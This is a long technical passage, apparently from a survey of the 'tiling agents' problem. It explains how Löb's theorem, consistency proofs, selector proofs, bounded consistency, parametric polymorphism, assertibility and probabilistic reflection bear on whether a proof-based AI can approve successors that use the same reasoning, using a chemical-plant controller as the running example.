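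Multiplication matters because it corresponds to joining texts. If we code texts in a 50-symbol alphabet as numbers in base 50, joining a three-symbol text to a four-symbol text gives a seven-symbol text whose code is roughly the product of the other two. The proof of Löb's theorem requires T to prove that a proof of A → B and a proof of A always combine into a proof of B. A theory that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product may be unable to prove that the combined proof exists.

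Giving up multiplication does not by itself let a theory prove its own consistency. Pudlák and Robert Solovay, using methods of Edward Nelson, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris, showed that the second incompleteness theorem also applies to much weaker theories if they use ordinary deduction, which includes the rule modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). Such a theory cannot prove its own consistency even if it proves that x + 1 always exists but not that sums and products do. Willard therefore has two families of theories that prove their own consistency. One keeps ordinary deduction but does not prove that x + 1 always exists. The other keeps addition but replaces ordinary deduction with semantic tableaux, a method without modus ponens that proves P by assuming ¬P and splitting it into simpler cases until each contains a contradiction.

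There is little room to improve on these results. Willard's earlier paper, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), reports that the tableau theories can no longer verify their own consistency once they include multiplication as a total function. It also describes an axiom system for which no consistent extension can prove its own tableau consistency, but which can have a self-justifying extension under the closely related Herbrand method. Some tableau proofs are exponentially shorter than their Herbrand counterparts, and this difference is enough to make Gödel's theorem apply again.

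According to Willard, all his self-justifying systems still prove analogues of every Π₁ theorem of PA, in a slightly different language. This is useful for verification because many safety claims are Π₁. However, the systems lose short proofs about very large numbers. A theory with multiplication can get from 2 to 2^(2^100) by squaring 100 times, while a theory with only doubling needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. Willard accepts this limitation, arguing that problems such as global warming do not require short proofs that such numbers exist, while any reasoner, human or computer, needs at least a partial grasp of its own consistency.

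Willard's theories also cannot verify a program that multiplies two whole numbers of any size. A proof that the program always halts with the right answer would show that every product exists, which they cannot prove. This obstacle doesn't apply to a circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers, because its results have a fixed upper limit.

Now suppose that the parent and its successor both use one of the tableau theories, W. The parent can prove that the successor will never derive a contradiction. To conclude from this that the successor is safe, the parent has to combine a proof that no accident will happen with the record of an accident to get a proof of a contradiction. But combining them takes modus ponens, which tableaux lack. Translating the result into a tableau proof can lengthen it enormously, and W may be unable to prove that such a long proof exists. Willard reported in 2001 that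 his systems are too weak to prove their own reflection principle and prove only an approximation to it. So W's proof of its own consistency does not let the parent approve the successor in the way that Con(T) would.

W's consistency axiom also gives no evidence that W is consistent, since an inconsistent theory can have an axiom stating its own consistency. The evidence is Willard's proof that W is consistent, which he carried out in ordinary mathematics, outside W.

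### Selector proofs

Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA and ordinary deduction. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, a paper that the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published in 2025, goes back to David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central goal of mathematics in the 1920s. On Artemov's reading, Hilbert understood the consistency of PA as an infinite series of claims, "D is not a proof of 0 = 1", one for each derivation D. PA can prove every true claim in the series by checking D, but this alone gives no general method that PA itself can verify. Artemov therefore asks for two things:

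- a **selector**, which is a computable function s that turns each derivation D into a PA proof that D is not a proof of 0 = 1;
- a **verifier**, which is a single PA proof that the selector succeeds for every D.

Together they make up a selector proof. What the verifier establishes is

PA ⊢ for every x, Proof(s(x), ¬Proof(x, ⊥)),

whereas Con(PA) is the sentence "for every x, ¬Proof(x, ⊥)". The verifier shows that each claim in the series has a proof. To conclude inside PA that all the claims are true, one would need a reflection principle.

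An example Moshe Vardi suggested in 2021 shows the idea in its simplest form. Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ be PA₀ plus Con(PA₀), and so on, and let PA^ω contain the axioms of all these theories. A derivation D in PA^ω is finite, so it uses axioms only up to some PAₙ. The selector finds n and uses the axiom Con(PAₙ) to prove that D does not prove 0 = 1. PA^ω can verify that the selector works for every D, though it cannot prove Con(PA^ω).

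PA has no such axioms to cite, so its selector is more elaborate. The natural argument is that every line of D is true and 0 = 1 is false, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D. Tarski's theorem prevents PA from defining truth for all its formulas at once, but PA can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. For each n there is a formula Trₙ, a partial truth definition, such that PA proves Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every formula φ whose quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") alternate at most about n times. Given D, the selector works as follows:

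1. It joins all the lines of D into one long conjunction and picks an n large enough for it.
2. It writes out a PA proof of the conjunction, using D itself, which proves every line.
3. It derives that Trₙ holds of the conjunction.
4. It proves that Trₙ does not hold of 0 = 1.
5. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not among the lines of D.

Every step is mechanical, so PA can verify that the recipe works for all derivations. But more complex derivations need a larger n, and no single Trₙ is enough for all of them.

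In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs that the selector produces fit into some fixed, finite part of PA. The selector for consistency is non-compact because, as n grows, the proofs about Trₙ use more and more of PA's infinitely many induction axioms. Gadsby showed that a series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a compact selector proof in PA exactly when PA proves "for every x, F(x)". One direction holds because PA proves the reflection principle for each finite part of itself. The second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out only compact proofs of PA's consistency, so the non-compact proof does not contradict it.

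The Goodstein program is another example, since PA's method of proving that it halts for each starting number gives a non-compact selector proof.

### The dispute over what Artemov proved

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) goes much further and concludes from this that the "Unprovability of Consistency Thesis" is false. The thesis holds that no proof of a system's consistency can be formalised in the system itself. Artemov says that rejecting it removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. The 2024 paper had already argued that a theory can now serve as its own "trusted core", without needing a tower of ever stronger theories like the ladder described earlier.

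Artemov's main argument is that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) fails in some of these models, but only because an extra element counts as the code of a "proof" of 0 = 1. No actual derivation has such a code. The series of claims about actual derivations avoids this problem, and Artemov regards it as the faithful statement of consistency.

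An obvious objection to selector proofs of consistency is that they are too easy to get. Artemov gives an example of a fake selector proof. Given D, the selector checks whether D proves 0 = 1. If D does not, the record of the check is the required proof. If D does, the selector derives "D does not prove 0 = 1" from the contradiction, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. It is easy to prove in PA that this selector always succeeds, and it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent.

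Artemov replies that a consistency proof must also be convincing as ordinary mathematics, and that formalising it in PA only shows that it uses no outside assumptions. The argument from partial truth definitions meets this standard, but the fake selector does not. Artemov adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem depends on a similar judgement, because Rosser's artificial provability predicate gives a "consistency" sentence that PA does prove. This is a fair reply to a philosopher, but it is of little use to an agent that follows a formal rule, because the rule can only test the formalisation, not whether the argument is convincing.

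Gadsby declines to judge whether PA has proved its own consistency in the sense that matters, and treats selector proofs as a technical tool. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, is sympathetic to Artemov and extends the construction to ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice. But Grobner also acknowledges that selector proofs provide neither Con(T) nor a general way to infer A from "T proves A".

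The parent needs that passage because its rule requires a proof in T of one sentence, "for every x, if the successor does x, then Safe(x)". Artemov proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove this sentence if it could not before. Selector proofs do let a machine certify each derivation it has, which is how the survey describes self-verification. But a machine can already check that a derivation it has does not end in 0 = 1 by reading the last line, and Gödel's theorem never prevented this.

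The designers could change the rule so that the parent may do x once it has a selector proof of the series "step 0 is not an accident", "step 1 is not an accident" and so on. According to a theorem in Gadsby's paper, if a computation can settle each F(n), then T has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1) and so on exactly when T proves Con(T) → "for every x, F(x)". The new rule would therefore permit the same actions as the old rule with the stronger theory T + Con(T). The parent could then approve a successor that acts on ordinary proofs in T, but to approve a successor with the new rule, it would need a selector proof that T + Con(T) is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and Gadsby's theorem gives the same result for T. The parent therefore still could not approve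 a successor that uses the same rule as itself.

Adding a rule of inference can also strengthen a theory. Joseph Shoenfield's restricted ω-rule lets a theory conclude "for every x, F(x)" once a computable function produces proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. PA could derive Con(PA) with this rule, but Artemov stresses that the rule, unlike selector proofs, makes the theory stronger. He sees the same pattern in Bryan Ford's reflective grounded arithmetic, a system from 2026 that does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Ford adds an "adoption" rule to derive a consistency sentence, and the rule strictly extends the original system. A parent that uses a strengthened theory has to trust successors that use the same strengthened theory, so it faces the original problem again.

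### Bounded consistency and what it costs

Real successors have limited time and memory, so the parent may only need to prove that no proof below a certain length ends in a contradiction. Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n or fewer symbols". A consistent T can prove Con(T, n) for each particular n by checking every possible proof of that length or shorter, but even for n = 1,000 the resulting proof is far too long to write out.

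Much shorter proofs exist. As Grobner explains, Pudlák showed in 1986 that for PA and ZF the length of the shortest proof of Con(T, n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These proofs also use partial truth definitions, which are enough because a proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols. If the power were 2, and ignoring constant factors, the proof for n = 1,000 would have about a million symbols.

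The parent can also use bounded consistency to rule out accidents over a limited period. Suppose that the successor acts only on proofs of at most n symbols, and that the record of the plant's first t steps takes r symbols. If the successor found a proof of Safe(x) and an accident followed within t steps, the proof and the record would give a contradiction in slightly more than n + r symbols. So a proof of Con(T, m), with m slightly larger than n + r, guarantees that no action the successor takes will cause an accident within t steps.

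For example, suppose n is a million symbols, each step of the plant lasts one minute, and the record needs 1,000 symbols per step. A million steps cover almost two years, and r is a billion. Whether the guarantee is practical then depends on the exponent of m in the length of the proof of Con(T, m). If the proof has about m² symbols, it takes 10¹⁸ symbols, or an exabyte at one byte per symbol. If its length is proportional to m, it takes a few gigabytes, depending on the constant.

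We can also derive a lower limit on proof length by repeating the proof of Löb's theorem and counting symbols. Let □ₙP mean "P has a proof of at most n symbols". For simplicity, suppose that recording the check of an m-symbol proof takes about m² symbols. Let L be a sentence for which T proves L ↔ (□ₘL → P), and let n be slightly more than m².

1. If L has a proof of at most m symbols, the record of checking it proves □ₘL in about m² symbols. Together, the two proofs give a proof of P within n symbols. T can establish this briefly, so it has a short proof of □ₘL → □ₙP.
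2. Suppose that T proves □ₙP → P in ℓ symbols. Then T proves □ₘL → P, and therefore L, in slightly more than ℓ symbols.
3. If this proof of L has at most m symbols, then the record of checking it proves □ₘL, and T proves P.

Since m is about √n, T can prove □ₙP → P in far fewer than √n symbols only if it also proves P, with a proof of roughly n symbols at most. If T does not prove P, then any proof in T that "if a proof of P turns up within n symbols, then P is true" must have at least about √n symbols. When P is 0 = 1, this statement is Con(T, n). Pudlák's lower bound for Con(T, n) has the same form, some fixed power of n. In 1987 Pudlák showed that for certain theories with finitely many axioms, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) has between about n/(log n)² and n symbols, up to constant factors.

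A bounded parent can approve a bounded successor, but the proof it needs gets longer as the limit on the successor's proofs rises. If approving a successor limited to proofs of n symbols takes a proof of n² symbols, a parent that can handle proofs of 10¹² symbols can approve a successor limited to 10⁶, which can approve one limited to 1,000. This is the same ladder as before, with proof length in place of logical strength. The lower bound of √n is less than n, so it does not show that the limit must shrink. In the range that Pudlák found in 1987, whether a parent can approve a successor with the same limit as its own may depend on constant factors and on how proofs are written in the theory.

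The parent would not need a separate proof for each limit if it had one general argument for all limits. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this, and the symbol count above shows why. Let f(k) be the limit on proof length for the sentence P(k), and suppose that T has a single proof, covering every k, of "if P(k) has a proof within f(k) symbols, then P(k)". Applying this proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the length of the resulting proof grows only logarithmically in k. If f(k) grows fast enough, then √f(k) exceeds that length for all sufficiently large k, and the three steps above show that T proves P(k) for those k.

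Now let P(k) be Safe(7) for every k, where action 7 opens the drain valve while the reactor is hot. If the parent could show with a single argument that a successor is right about action 7 at every limit, T would prove that action 7 is safe. But a consistent T that describes the plant correctly proves that action 7 is unsafe, so it has no such argument. The parent can prove that a successor is right up to any particular limit, but a line of agents that keeps raising its limit needs a new proof each time, and these proofs eventually get longer.

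## Proof-based agents that can approve their successors

The sequence of theories described earlier ends after a fixed number of generations. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence in which every agent trusts the next and none reasons in a theory weaker than PA. Such sequences exist, but the most straightforward ones consist of theories that prove false statements.

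### A ladder with no bottom

One construction uses an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each Uₙ contains PA and the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁: if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ. An agent that reasons in Uₙ can then approve a successor that acts on proofs in Uₙ₊₁.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. The definition is possible because the self-reference trick behind Löb's theorem lets a program that lists the axioms of Uₙ refer to its own output for n + 1.

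In this simple form, however, all the theories are inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Suppose Uₖ is consistent. It proves that Uₖ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves D. Since Uₖ also contains PA, the theory PA + D must be consistent.
2. PA can carry out step 1, so PA + D proves its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is inconsistent, so PA refutes D. PA is sound, so no theory in the sequence is consistent.

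Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by making the axioms conditional. In a version that uses ZFC, the axioms of Uₙ read "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true". For any particular n, PA can check the numbers up to n one at a time. If ZFC is consistent, the check succeeds, so Uₙ proves the full reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n, so step 2 no longer works.

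To see that the new theories are consistent, suppose ZFC had a contradiction with code number N. The condition would fail from N onwards, U_N would be no stronger than PA, and the theories before it would form an ordinary finite ladder. ZFC can prove such a ladder sound, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent". Now suppose U₀ were inconsistent. The proof of the contradiction could be checked in ZFC, so ZFC would prove that U₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, U₀ is too, and the same argument works for every Uₙ.

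The drawback is that every Uₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If we add "ZFC is consistent" to each theory, all the conditions hold, and each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. The three steps above then show that the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so each Uₙ refutes the added sentence. The theories Uₙ are therefore consistent but unsound, as Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* also notes.

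### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox shows how the same unsoundness that gives an agent a false belief about ZFC can also affect what the agent does, even though such a belief might seem harmless in an agent that runs a chemical plant.

Suppose somebody has to press a button, and any day will do. Agent n is in charge on day n and reasons in Uₙ. It searches for a proof that if it hands over to agent n + 1 without pressing the button, a later agent will press it. If it finds such a proof within a generous time limit, it hands over. Otherwise it presses the button.

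Uₙ proves the following about agent n + 1:

1. It will either press the button or hand over.
2. If it hands over, it has found a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press the button.
3. Whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, so a later agent will press it.

Either way, some agent presses the button after day n. Agent n finds this short proof and hands the task to its successor. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

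U₀ therefore proves that somebody presses the button on some day. U₀ also proves, for each day, that nobody presses it on that day, because the agent's search that day is a finite computation. These theorems do not contradict each other, since U₀ has no single proof that covers all days. But they can all hold only in a non-standard model, where the press happens on a "day" later than every ordinary number. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general theorem that if each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the next one sound, all of them have only non-standard models. Replacing the condition about ZFC with a cleverer one would therefore not help.

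A deadline would prevent endless delay, as would a goal that gives more credit for pressing the button sooner. Without either, even a finite line of agents can delay long enough to do damage. If the plant runs for 30 years, the agents can put off an open-ended repair the whole time, with a valid proof each day that handing over is fine. A person would see at once that somebody has to press the button, so these theories do not capture the kind of trust that people have in their own future reasoning.

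A weaker form of trust, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, avoids the paradox. Fallenstein's note, based on work with Paul Christiano, constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories with this property. One way to get such a sequence is to keep the condition about ZFC but replace "whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true" with "Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". The earlier argument still shows that every theory is consistent if ZFC is. So the axiom that each theory adds to PA is true, and all the theories are sound.

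As with Con(T) earlier, consistency is enough to approve a successor when the goal is that no step is ever an accident. The plant's agents can then hand over forever, reasoning in sound theories that all contain PA. This solves the problem of lost strength, but only for goals of that form. "Somebody will press the button" has a different form, and a consistent theory can prove it even if it is false, because no finite record refutes it. Agent n therefore cannot conclude from agent n + 1's proof that anyone will press the button. The agents also cannot all hand over, because that would require a proof of something false and their theories are sound.

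Logicians have studied a series of properties between consistency and soundness, called n-consistency, which get stronger as n grows. No computer can generate an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) studies sequences too complex for a computer to generate, and finds that whether such a sequence exists also depends on how it is encoded in arithmetic.

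### A constant for the remaining trust

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses one theory for all generations. Its language has an extra constant, κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. In a simple form, the theory K consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

K's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so K's theorems hold for 0. If κ is 1, the axioms amount to the claim that K's theorems hold for 0, which we have just shown, so the theorems hold for 1 as well. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on.

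Suppose each agent at the plant takes an action only if it has a proof in K that the action leads to no accident for κ days. A parent considers spending today on the handover to a successor with the same theory and rule. The successor will act only on proofs that its actions lead to no accident for κ days, and the axiom lets the parent conclude that they lead to none for κ − 1 days. Adding today makes κ days, as the parent's rule requires. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. Since K is sound for every value of κ, a person looking at the whole line of agents can conclude that no accident will happen on any day. This conclusion cannot be proved in K, because K's guarantee extends only to κ.

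Adding the axiom κ > 0 would make K inconsistent by Löb's theorem, because K would then prove "if K proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So K has to allow for κ = 0, where the agent has no remaining trust, and this limits the goals that K can handle. If the goal is that somebody presses the button within κ days, an agent that hands over without pressing fails when κ is 0. K is sound for that value, so it cannot prove that handing over achieves the goal, and the agent presses the button today.

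This rules out procrastination, but it also stops the agent from leaving the button to a successor that is certain to press it tomorrow. The designers can allow such delays by setting a deadline, for example by counting it as an accident if the button is still unpressed at the end of day 100.

### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Model polymorphism also lets the amount of trust vary, but expresses that amount in set theory. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL is much stronger than PA.

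HOL cannot prove its own reflection principle, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of the usual axioms of set theory. The model gives meaning to every sentence of "inner HOL", a copy of the logic formalised within HOL itself. Earlier work had proved inner HOL's rules sound, so whatever inner HOL proves is true in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar's software then generates a proof that a given sentence has the same meaning in the model as it has outside. Together, these results give "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

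The reflection works only once, because proofs in inner HOL cannot use the assumption about the cardinal. To show why it needs to work repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One reflection principle is enough if the replacement mechanism must stay the same. But if an update may also change the mechanism, the new version needs a reflection principle for its own updates, the version after that needs another, and so on.

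Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t distinct strongly inaccessible cardinals, all large enough for HOL's basic types. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL that "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)". Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that if such a proof exists, then LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Engineers can use this result to verify an initial version v₀.

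1. They prove Safe(0, v₀) directly, by checking everything except the replacement mechanism.
2. For v₀ to be safe for t + 1 updates, every v that it installs has to be safe for t updates.
3. Each such v came with the required proof, so LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
4. Therefore LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Steps 1 and 4 show that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₀). This is the same statement that v₀ requires of its replacements. Reflection uses up one cardinal and an update uses up one unit of t, so the losses cancel. Later versions can rely on the same argument, even if their replacement mechanism is different. One proof covers every t, so the designers no longer have to fix the number of generations in advance.

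To conclude unconditionally that v₀ is safe, somebody still has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinite size that set theorists often assume. The assumption is explicit, and set theorists have studied it for its own sake, though it may seem odd that the safety of a file depends on it. The guarantee has the same form as in parametric polymorphism. It covers what must not happen within t updates, so an agent cannot use it to justify putting off a task forever.

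The automation that produces reflection theorems took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof scripts. The self-replacing operating system was only an illustration, and Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system to future work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation ran into difficulties that were not apparent from the theory, mainly because of HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object. The next goal was to build toy models of agents in HOL.

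### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver changed the rule that permits actions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a preprint that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited, adds to arithmetic a predicate Assert(P), "P is assertible". Assert(P) means that P has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in any particular system.

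The predicate's axioms let an agent combine assertible sentences in the usual ways. For example, if P and P → Q are assertible, so is Q, and if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. The capture axiom is P → Assert(P). Weaver leaves out the converse, Assert(P) → P, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the converse itself. He also does not assume that a sentence containing Assert is either true or false.

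Let S be a theory that extends PA, and let S⁺ be S with these axioms and a further one stating that all the others are assertible. S⁺ proves, in one general statement, that whatever S⁺ proves is assertible. The argument is by induction on the lines of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and each step of deduction preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is Assert(P), not P. Weaver also shows that if S is sound, S⁺ never proves Assert(P), Assert(Assert(P)), and so on, for any false sentence P of arithmetic.

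Weaver's "box rule" lets an agent act on Assert(P) in any way it could act on P. An agent that knows its assistant has found a proof of Safe(12) can therefore carry out action 12 without reading the proof. Under the rule, an agent can also act on the kind of evidence a selector proof provides. If S⁺ proves that each claim "step n is not an accident" has a proof, then each claim is assertible, and so is "no step is an accident".

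The permission is only as reliable as the theory S, and consistency alone does not make S reliable. Weaver's example is the theory from earlier that adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA and so proves that 0 = 1 has a proof. The extended theory then proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the box rule permits every action.

Even when S is sound, S⁺ cannot prove that the rule forbids anything. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible".

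1. If L holds, then L is assertible by capture, which contradicts L. So S⁺ proves ¬L, and by capture ¬L is assertible.
2. Suppose that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then L is not assertible either, since together with ¬L it would make 0 = 1 assertible. But that is exactly what L states, and S⁺ has just refuted L.

So S⁺ refutes "0 = 1 is not assertible". Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives the same result in a later system and calls a related result "not a happy conclusion", though not a contradiction. It does not follow that 0 = 1 is assertible, because the logic does not allow inferring a statement from the refutation of its negation. Weaver takes the result to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. In the plant example, S⁺ cannot prove that Safe(7) is not assertible, although action 7 floods the building,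 so the gatekeeper's refusals are as hard to prove as before.

The box rule works well for an assistant that only proves theorems, and Weaver suggests limiting the second agent to that role. If the successor itself acts on proofs of Assert(Safe(x)), the parent can prove only Assert(Assert(Safe(x))) about the successor's actions, so the parent's rule has to allow one more layer of Assert than the successor's. In a line of such agents, each needs one more layer than the next, so any finite starting number eventually runs out. To avoid this, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1, and lets agent i act on κᵢ layers. No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease forever, but natural numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. The equations are therefore consistent, and every agent in the infinite line can approve the next in the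 same theory.

Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem, as currently posed, is unlikely to have a standard one. The new rules also no longer satisfy the box rule. The procrastination paradox raises a more serious objection, because an agent may hand over to the next agent as soon as it proves that the next agent will act in some way. If handing over counts as acting, every agent in the line may leave the button to the next.

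### Comparing a successor with its parent

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 forum post by the user cousin_it, reduces the problem to programs that answer whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept a given program as their successor. A program is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program in every line of successors that starts from it; otherwise it is a loser. To set aside limits on computing power, the programs can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

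A program that accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle. The post then considers a program X that accepts Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Call the quoted sentence Q, and suppose that PA proves Q. Then X accepts Y. If Y is a loser, X is a loser too, because it accepted one. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner, which is Q. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if Q is provable, then Q", and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. This holds for any Y, even one that refuses chocolate.

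The post's solution is to count generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now always takes chocolate and accepts Y when PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. If X accepts a program that loses in n steps, X loses in n + 1 steps, so the Löbian argument no longer works. PA trivially proves that X cannot lose in fewer steps than X, so X accepts itself. X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

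The proof that X is a winner assumes that PA is sound. X cannot lose in one step, because it takes chocolate. So no successor it accepts can lose in one step, which means X cannot lose in two. Therefore no accepted successor can lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on.

X avoids the loss of strength, but it cannot approve a successor that uses a stronger theory. Suppose Y follows the same kind of rule with ZFC in place of PA. If ZFC were inconsistent, Y would accept programs that refuse chocolate and would lose in two steps. To approve Y, X would therefore need a proof in PA that if PA is sound enough to keep X from losing in two steps, then ZFC is consistent. No such proof exists if ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so given such a proof it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory like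 ZFC.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) solves the same puzzle in another way. Call a program good if it takes chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the self-reference trick makes it legitimate. Payor's program takes chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good. T can prove from this rule that the program itself is good, so the program accepts itself as a successor.

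As shown earlier, a parent that accepts any proof that its successor follows the same rule cannot prove that the grandchild is safe. Payor's definition does not require the parent to do so. T proves that a safety proof will exist for each new successor, and the program's designer infers from the soundness of T that every program in the line takes chocolate.

The program accepts every successor that T proves is a winner in the 2017 sense. A reader worried that the self-referential definition might have many versions, whose programs would not trust one another. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent. Another reader proposed accepting successors on probabilistic evidence, the approach that Demski and colleagues pursue. Payor expected that whatever works with probabilities can be made to work in logic.

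Payor calls the result "brittle" and says the idea is at least 13 years old. The program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, rather than for the proof itself. To accept this successor, T would have to infer from a proof that a sentence is provable that the sentence is in fact provable, which it cannot do in general. The necessary layers of "T proves" had to be put in by hand, and Payor would like them to follow from a general theory of self-trust.

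Again, it is not enough for T to be consistent. Suppose T is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T then proves that every sentence has a proof, and therefore that any program that takes chocolate is good, including one that will accept a successor that refuses chocolate. The 2017 rule also fails with this theory. T proves that X accepts everything and so loses in two steps, so Y only has to take chocolate to satisfy the rule.

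## Trust by probability instead of proof

The parent agent at the chemical plant acts only when T proves that an action is safe, a stricter standard than anyone applies to human engineers. Suppose it instead acts when "this action is safe" has a probability of at least 99%. Its successor's conclusions then only need to be probable, given that the successor found them probable. The parent no longer has to prove that they are all true.

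Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to such an agent, because the theorem's proof repeatedly infers B from A → B and A, and B can be less probable than either premise. If A → B and A each have a probability of 99%, B may have a probability of only 98%. The failure of this proof does not show that an agent can consistently trust probabilities in the way it would like to trust proofs. To establish that, someone has to show that a suitable set of probabilities exists.

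### Probabilities for sentences about probability

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved a result of this kind in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They took a language that can express arithmetic and added a symbol P for the probability of a sentence. The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B. They also have to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P, and all rational numbers a and b:

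if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.62, for example, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and does the same for any narrower interval around 0.62. But it need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.62.

The intervals have to be open, meaning that they exclude their endpoints. A reader of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quoted a version whose condition is a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, but that version cannot hold. A theorem has probability exactly 1, so setting a and b to 1 would make it certain that the theorem's probability lies strictly between 1 and 1, which is impossible.

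Open intervals also deal with the sentence "my probability is below one half". Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

1. If P(G) were below 1/2, the principle would give "P(G) < 1/2" a probability of 1. G would then also have probability 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If P(G) were above 1/2, the principle would give "P(G) > 1/2" a probability of 1. G would then have probability 0, which is also a contradiction.
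3. So P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and gives a probability of 1/2 to its being below 1/2.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define its own truth can still contain its own probability function. The drawback is that the system is slightly imprecise about its own probabilities. G is false, since P(G) is not below 1/2, but the system gives it a probability of 1/2. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead allows some sentences to have only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1. The 2013 draft objects to a similar treatment of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false, because it would leave many of the sentences that matter for self-reference undefined.

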